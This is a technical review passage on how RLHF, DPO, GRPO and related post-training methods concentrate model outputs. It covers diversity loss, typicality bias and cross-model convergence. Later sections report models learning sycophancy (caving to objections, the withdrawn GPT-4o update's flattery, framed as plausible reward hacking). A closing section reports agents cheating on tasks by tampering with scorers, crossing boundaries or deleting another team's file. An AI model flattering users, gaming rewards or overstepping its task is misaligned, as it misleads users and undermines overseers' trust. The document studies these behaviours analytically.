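$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

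Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and the reference model gives each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives A 60% of the time, matching the preferences. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of A to B rises from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}$, so the policy gives A about 98% of the time. This holds for both PPO and DPO. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, and at the lower end the policy almost never gives B.

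The value $\beta = 1$ is special only because Bradley–Terry rewards are measured in log-odds. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10. So a developer who rescales the reward model's scores before running PPO changes how much variety a given $\beta$ preserves, and the same $\beta$ in DPO may preserve a different amount.

Best-of-n can concentrate on the majority's favorite even faster, because it uses only the order of the scores. In the example, best-of-6 returns A unless all six draws are B, so it returns A 98.4% of the time. That rate would be the same whether 51% or 99% of people preferred A.

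Some of this sharpening may be useful. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, much of which is thought to be random error. If 40% of the votes for B were mistakes by people who would prefer A on reflection, amplifying the majority would correct some of them. The preference data alone isn't enough to distinguish such mistakes from real differences in taste.

The reference model also affects which answers remain likely after fine-tuning. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the ideal policy. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 10% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. If both answers have the same reward, the ideal policy keeps this 100-to-1 ratio for every $\beta$.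 At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward only 0.46 higher would make the rarer answer equally likely.

One might expect the forward KL divergence to preserve more answers than the backward divergence that PPO and DPO use, since it tends to spread a policy out. But that tendency comes from fitting a policy to a fixed target. When the divergence is a penalty subtracted from a reward, changing its direction changes the target itself. With the forward penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the ideal policy is

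$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again preserve the reference model's ratio. The next table shows how often the ideal policy gives A when 60% of people prefer it.

| KL penalty | β | Reference model gives A 50% of the time | Reference model gives A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 1 | 60.0% | 14.3% |
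| Backward | 0.1 | 98.3% | 86.5% |
| Backward | 0.01 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Forward | 1 | 59.8% | 15.2% |
| Forward | 0.1 | 89.2% | 78.5% |
| Forward | 0.01 | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The forward penalty leaves the minority answer more probability at low $\beta$, but the policy still concentrates on A. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that both directions of the penalty usually specify a concentrated target when regularization is weak. Their remedy, MARA, changes the target to have several peaks.

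### Adding variety without raising β

The KL penalty combines two terms. One discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference model, and the other rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the terms separate weights. The weight $\beta$ still controls the pull of the reference model, while $\alpha$ controls entropy. The ideal policy for two responses becomes

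$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives ordinary PPO or DPO. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives A 60% of the time if the reference model is indifferent, and 55% of the time if the reference model gives A only 10% of the time. A small change to the DPO loss is enough to train toward this target:

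$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token distribution at every step. This also makes nonsensical tokens more likely, and the risk accumulates over a long response. If the chance that each token is bad rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 200-token response contains at least one bad token rises from 18% to 87%. SPL instead flattens the distribution over whole responses, which preserves their ranking by probability.

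Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on HH-RLHF with DPO and SPL, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. SPL had a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO sampled at higher temperatures on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. On six of them, it also beat DPO combined with sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens. Very large values of $\alpha$ lowered quality, though the responses seldom became nonsense.

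They also tested whether variety helps on mathematics, counting a problem as solved if any of up to 128 attempts succeeded. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard arithmetic problems, SPL solved 10% more problems than DPO and needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Repetition explains part of the gap, because 30% to 40% of DPO's 128 solutions were duplicates. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the DPO model's answer probabilities were less well calibrated than the SFT model's, but raising $\alpha$ in SPL brought the calibration error below the SFT model's.

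Since SPL and DPO used the same preference pairs and nearly the same loss, these results are good evidence that the regularizer affects diversity, but weaker evidence about what each of its two terms contributes. Every run used $\beta = 0.1$, so SPL was not compared with DPO at a higher $\beta$, which would also reduce the sharpening but would keep the policy closer to the reference model.

### Comparing the training methods

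*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of SFT, best-of-n and PPO. The PPO models handled unfamiliar prompts better than the SFT models but gave less varied outputs. According to Shypula and colleagues, diversity on summarization fell on both lexical and embedding measures. The SFT models learned only from demonstrations, so comparing them with the PPO models can't separate the effect of PPO from that of the preferences.

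Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained the same LLaMA 7B SFT model with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of instruction-following and safety preferences. They also applied best-of-16 to the SFT model, using PPO's reward model.

The next table shows their results at a temperature of 1. Factuality is the share of answers to AlpacaEval prompts that a larger model judged at least as accurate as the reference answers. Safety is the share of harmful requests in the BeaverTails test set that the model answered, so lower is better. The diversity columns are averages over four test sets, calculated from the published results.

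| Method | Factuality | Harmful requests answered | Embedding distance | Entailment measure | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.5% | 58.1% | 0.282 | 0.739 | 0.770 |
| PPO | 58.9% | 17.9% | 0.279 | 0.759 | 0.770 |
| DPO | 66.2% | 11.0% | 0.264 | 0.741 | 0.781 |
| KTO | 66.9% | 28.6% | 0.240 | 0.738 | 0.784 |
| ORPO | 62.1% | 41.6% | 0.289 | 0.754 | 0.800 |
| Best-of-16 | 62.6% | 45.3% | – | – | – |

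The methods differed greatly in safety but only slightly in diversity. KTO had the lowest embedding distance, yet its word sequences were more varied than the SFT model's. Janiak and colleagues write that every method except ORPO reduced embedding diversity. However, PPO's average was almost the same as the SFT model's, and PPO scored higher than SFT on two of the four test sets. They combine the three measures into one overall score, which hides these conflicts.

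The settings could account for differences this small. $\beta$ was 0.4 for PPO, 0.1 for DPO, and 0.5 for KTO and ORPO, and it plays a different role in each loss. The researchers tuned PPO's penalty to keep its KL divergence below 6 but did not tune the other methods to match. They also did not measure the diversity of best-of-16 separately. This would take 256 generations per prompt to get 16 selected responses, but it would show how much diversity the reward model removes without any training.

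### Familiar text in the preference data

If annotators like conventional answers, a policy that follows their preferences faithfully will become more conventional. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators tend to favor responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are matched on correctness. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias.

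A weak bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose one of two equally good responses is twice as likely as the other under the reference model, and annotators choose it 55% of the time because it feels more familiar. The reward gap is only 0.2, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 7.4, so the familiar response ends up about 15 times as likely as the other. Collecting more data would only give a more precise estimate of the bias, and switching between PPO and DPO would not remove it.

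Zhang and colleagues also proposed Verbalized Sampling, a way around the problem that requires no training. It asks a model for several responses with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee. The method relies on the model still being able to produce less typical answers when a prompt calls for them. In a related result from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly among options picked the same one in more than 94% of calls.

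Other repetitive habits come from the training texts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The same paper describes a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites work by Karouzos and colleagues in which some model families lost the most diversity during SFT and others during DPO. The measure of diversity may also matter, because *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training affect the diversity of next-token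 predictions and of whole outputs differently.

### Collapse beyond the optimum

Typicality bias can't explain a loss of diversity when a program checks the answers, because all correct answers earn the same reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues studied this case with ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several correct solutions, such as coloring a graph. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of problem with three reinforcement learning objectives, including GRPO. Diversity among correct answers fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way before this training, but as few as 22 after training with a variant of GRPO.

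The reward doesn't favor this concentration. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy keeps correct answers in the reference model's proportions, and without one, every division of probability among them earns the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it through the updates, also using task rewards rather than preferences. In a simplified model with one adjustable score (a logit) per answer, the probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ of two answers change during training according to

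$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\, a_i - p_j\, a_j$$

where $a$ is each answer's advantage. If two answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains more, because the policy samples it more often.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 6% of the time, another correct answer 4% of the time, and a single wrong answer the other 90%. Under this equation, training without a KL penalty raises the ratio between the two correct answers from 1.5 to 1 at the start to 4.4 to 1 when the model reaches 90% accuracy, and to 12 to 1 at 99%. An update that multiplied both probabilities by the same factor would have kept the ratio at 1.5 to 1, so the extra concentration comes from the optimizer.

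Sinha and colleagues counteract this by dividing each answer's reward by its frequency in the sampled group. If six of eight responses give one correct answer and two give another, each copy of the first gets a reward of 1.33 and each copy of the second gets 4, so both answers receive the same total reward. They tested this on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. Ordinary GRPO converged to one region despite an entropy bonus, while the modified version covered all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The improvement was much smaller in four dimensions.

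Limited sampling makes lost diversity harder to recover. An answer with a probability of 1% is absent from 85% of groups of 16 responses, and training can't reinforce an answer the model doesn't sample. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore stored one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training on all of them equally. This improved both accuracy and diversity across three model sizes. When they replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, the model retained less diversity on several kinds of problem. On graph coloring, equal replay yielded about 0.6 more solutions per problem. Both methods used the same stored examples and training loss, so the comparison is good evidence that reinforcing common answers more often than rare ones reduces diversity.

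A KL penalty should eventually restore the reference model's proportions if training is exact. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that a larger penalty weight $\beta$ preserved more diversity in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the model solved fewer problems within eight attempts. At the same level of diversity, training with replay led to more solved problems on average than training with the penalty, though the penalty did better on two kinds of problem where the starting model's outputs were already varied.

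When a network cannot represent the ideal policy, even a correct objective can favor a policy that concentrates on few answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), which also considers correctness rewards, gives an example with three correct answers and two wrong ones. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in the base model's proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer in 88% of its responses. If the network could represent the ideal policy, that policy would have a higher reward minus KL penalty than both at any sufficiently small $\beta$. If it can represent only these two, the concentrated policy scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064. Lowering $\beta$ to gain accuracy can therefore reduce diversity far more than the ideal solution implies.

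It is unclear how much these effects add to the loss of diversity in preference training. Reward models seldom give two responses the same score, so the ideal policy is already concentrated at low $\beta$. Offline DPO doesn't sample from the policy, so it can't reinforce common answers merely because they appear more often. If sampling caused much of the loss, PPO should be less diverse than offline DPO when both use the same preferences and reach the same KL divergence. Janiak and colleagues found PPO slightly more diverse than DPO on the embedding and entailment measures, but they did not compare the two at equal KL divergence.

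## Evidence from released models

Most of the experiments so far used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and far shorter training runs than those used for commercial products. Released models show what the methods do at full scale, but they are weaker evidence about causes, because developers who choose different methods almost always also differ in base model, data, reward and budget. If one company's chatbot flatters users more than another's, any of these differences could be responsible. Open models are more useful when their developers publish the training data and a checkpoint from each stage, because other researchers can then repeat one stage with a single change.

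### Published recipes

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds of training, each with SFT followed by DPO. The SFT data included the model's own samples that a reward model rated highest, and the DPO data came from human comparisons. Meta mainly used the newest comparisons, whose responses came from recent versions of the model, so this was closer to online DPO than to training on a fixed dataset. Meta also added an SFT term to the DPO loss. It reports that it tried PPO too, but that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following exact instructions. The report gives no scores for the PPO runs, so readers can't judge how well Meta tuned them.

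Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes a different sequence for its largest models, with GRPO on problems with checkable answers and later a broader stage of reinforcement learning. Alibaba trained the smaller models to imitate the larger ones instead. On the 8B model, this gave higher scores than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing time. Computing time was therefore a major factor in both companies' choices.

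The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 using DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that every stage of training improved the reasoning models, and that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT. The two methods' contributions to the final model therefore can't be fully separated. Comparing the DPO checkpoint with the final one shows how much reinforcement learning adds after DPO, but not how well it would have worked in place of DPO.

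*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes where Ai2's preference pairs came from. The table includes this account.

| Model | Order of training | Source of preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | SFT on the model's best samples, then DPO, for six rounds | Human comparisons, mainly of recent versions' responses |
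| Qwen3, largest models | SFT, GRPO, more SFT, broader reinforcement learning | Checkable answers, later also other rewards |
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Responses from Tülu and other models, judged by a GPT model |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 125,000 pairs with Qwen3-32B preferred to Qwen3-0.6B; 125,000 pairs from 23 open models, judged by GPT-4.1; 10,000 longer conversations |

No two rows differ only in the method. Even very open developers leave gaps in their recipes. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated the post-training of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, but could not find the logged settings for the model's reinforcement learning. The names of Ai2's experiments included learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, but its published commands used 5 × 10⁻⁷.

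The same loss and data can also work on one model and fail on another. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) found that plain DPO on Olmo 3's preference pairs for reasoning models left Instella-MoE less accurate than it had been after SFT. The same recipe caused no such drop in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Instella-MoE sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and extra training terms keep their workloads balanced. With those terms switched off, DPO improved the model's helpfulness and preserved its reasoning, so the first run alone might have led someone to blame the DPO loss.

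DPO's early history is similar. Lambert recalls that people took until about the fall of 2023 to find the data and settings that made it work, and the loss did not change during that time.

### How Olmo 3 learned to give in

Blank and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, they objected in one of 11 ways, such as telling the model it was wrong and should admit the mistake. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

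Blank and colleagues repeated Olmo 3's DPO stage with different data and found that its effect on sycophancy depended on which responses were labelled as preferred. The released checkpoints alone would suggest that DPO itself makes models sycophantic. In half of Olmo 3's pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. After training on only these pairs, Olmo 3 gave in 35% of the time. With the labels reversed, so that the smaller model's responses were preferred, it gave in 0.6% of the time. Both runs used the same loss, starting model and responses.

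Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. This fits the derivation by Pan and colleagues, in which DPO rewards whatever is more typical of the source of the preferred responses. The preference pairs did not need to show sycophancy directly. Only 11 of Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 pairs had a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed a model wrongly giving in.

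Tülu 3's official DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy, but when Blank and colleagues kept its prompts and took the responses from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the rate of sycophancy. Both released models had used DPO, so the difference between them came largely from their preference data.

The loss still had some effect. SFT on the preferred responses alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other losses that use both preferred and rejected responses, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, raised it at least as much as DPO.

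### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Reinforcement learning can produce sycophancy too. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes much of the sycophancy in a model update to the reward. The company trains its models with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they sometimes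 favor agreeable answers.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the signal from user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.8. If user ratings have 10% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.65 to 0.44. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.56 to 0.50. Any optimizer that maximizes the second mix will favor the flattering answer, whether it is PPO, GRPO or best-of-n.

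OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the update's sycophancy. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

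The flattery after OpenAI's update is plausibly reward hacking caused by the reward, but the evidence doesn't come from a controlled experiment. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI doesn't mention a version trained without the user ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed. It also doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm, so we can't tell from its account whether another algorithm would have produced less flattery from the same rewards.

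### Similar answers from different developers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a good deal of similarity between different models' responses to open-ended requests. They gave 100 requests to 25 models, sampled 50 responses per request from each, and compared the responses' embeddings. Average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American developer, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. If the training method strongly shaped what models write, developers with different recipes should end up with models that differ more noticeably.

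Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text written by other models, but they say their study does not establish the cause. The second explanation is plausible because Olmo 3 was trained on pairs written by Qwen models and judged by GPT-4.1, and Instella-MoE then reused pairs from the same project. A pattern in the Qwen models' writing could spread to both models this way, whichever loss their developers used.

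Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the similarity further back, to pretraining. In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, responses to the same request were already very similar after SFT, and DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more so. The researchers also fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. For four of those topics, the model still strongly preferred one metaphor, such as a river for time. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich did not teach it that metaphor, but adding five to seven copies did. Base models also converged on favorite answers without any fine-tuning when given suitable prompts.

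The similarity may be much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even when their ideas differ. Using responses from 43 of the original study's models, they found that pairs with clearly different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. In the original study, 61% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety, so some excess similarity remains.

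This also weakens Fortier and colleagues' evidence about SFT. They used the same embedding model, and most of their similarity scores after SFT were above 0.7, which is roughly where the scores for answers with different ideas begin. The evidence from their metaphor experiments is stronger because they counted the ideas directly.

Neither study compared the models with people. In the responses that Schaeffer and colleagues labeled, 90% of the metaphors for time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Models that learned from human writing might be reproducing a common human choice.

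A cause shared by all models can't explain why some vary their answers much more than others. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped them by meaning. The average number of groups per question was 3.6 for Qwen3-14B, 7.3 for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 for Mistral 7B. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.3, so Qwen lost most of its variety after pretraining. The three fine-tuned models differ in size, data and method, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

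Two versions of Olmo 3 can be compared more closely because both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the version whose SFT data came from only two teacher models lost diversity most steeply during SFT. The other version, whose data came from more sources, lost it most steeply during DPO. The data thus affected which stage reduced diversity most.

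Shared data, from pretraining or from other models' outputs, is the better-supported explanation for why models give similar answers, but shared training methods could also explain part of the similarity. Most developers use SFT followed by DPO, reinforcement learning or both, and these methods all tend to concentrate a model's outputs on its most likely answers.

### Cheating rates in current models

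Differences between released models can be very large. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes this test, which has 25 scenarios with repeated runs. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scorer or crosses boundaries it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

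Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

The developers of these models don't publish full training recipes, so outsiders can't match the rates to methods or credit OpenAI's low rate to its optimizer. The models also differ in size, data and rewards. An agent may cheat more if its training tasks had graders it could fool, or less if its developer found and penalized such behavior. A more capable agent may also cheat less because it can finish the task honestly.

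The rates for Google's models alone span 54.8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 62 points between the best and worst models from all developers. If Google used the same optimizer throughout, something else caused most of the variation. If it changed optimizers between models, it also changed the models' size or generation, and the rates aren't enough to separate these effects.

The test covers finished models on new tasks, whereas the overoptimization experiments followed one policy during training. Each rate is an average over scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as one that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. Running the test on an open model's checkpoints before and after each training stage would show when cheating increased. To attribute the increase to the optimizer, researchers would still have to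 repeat that stage with a different optimizer and the same tasks and rewards.
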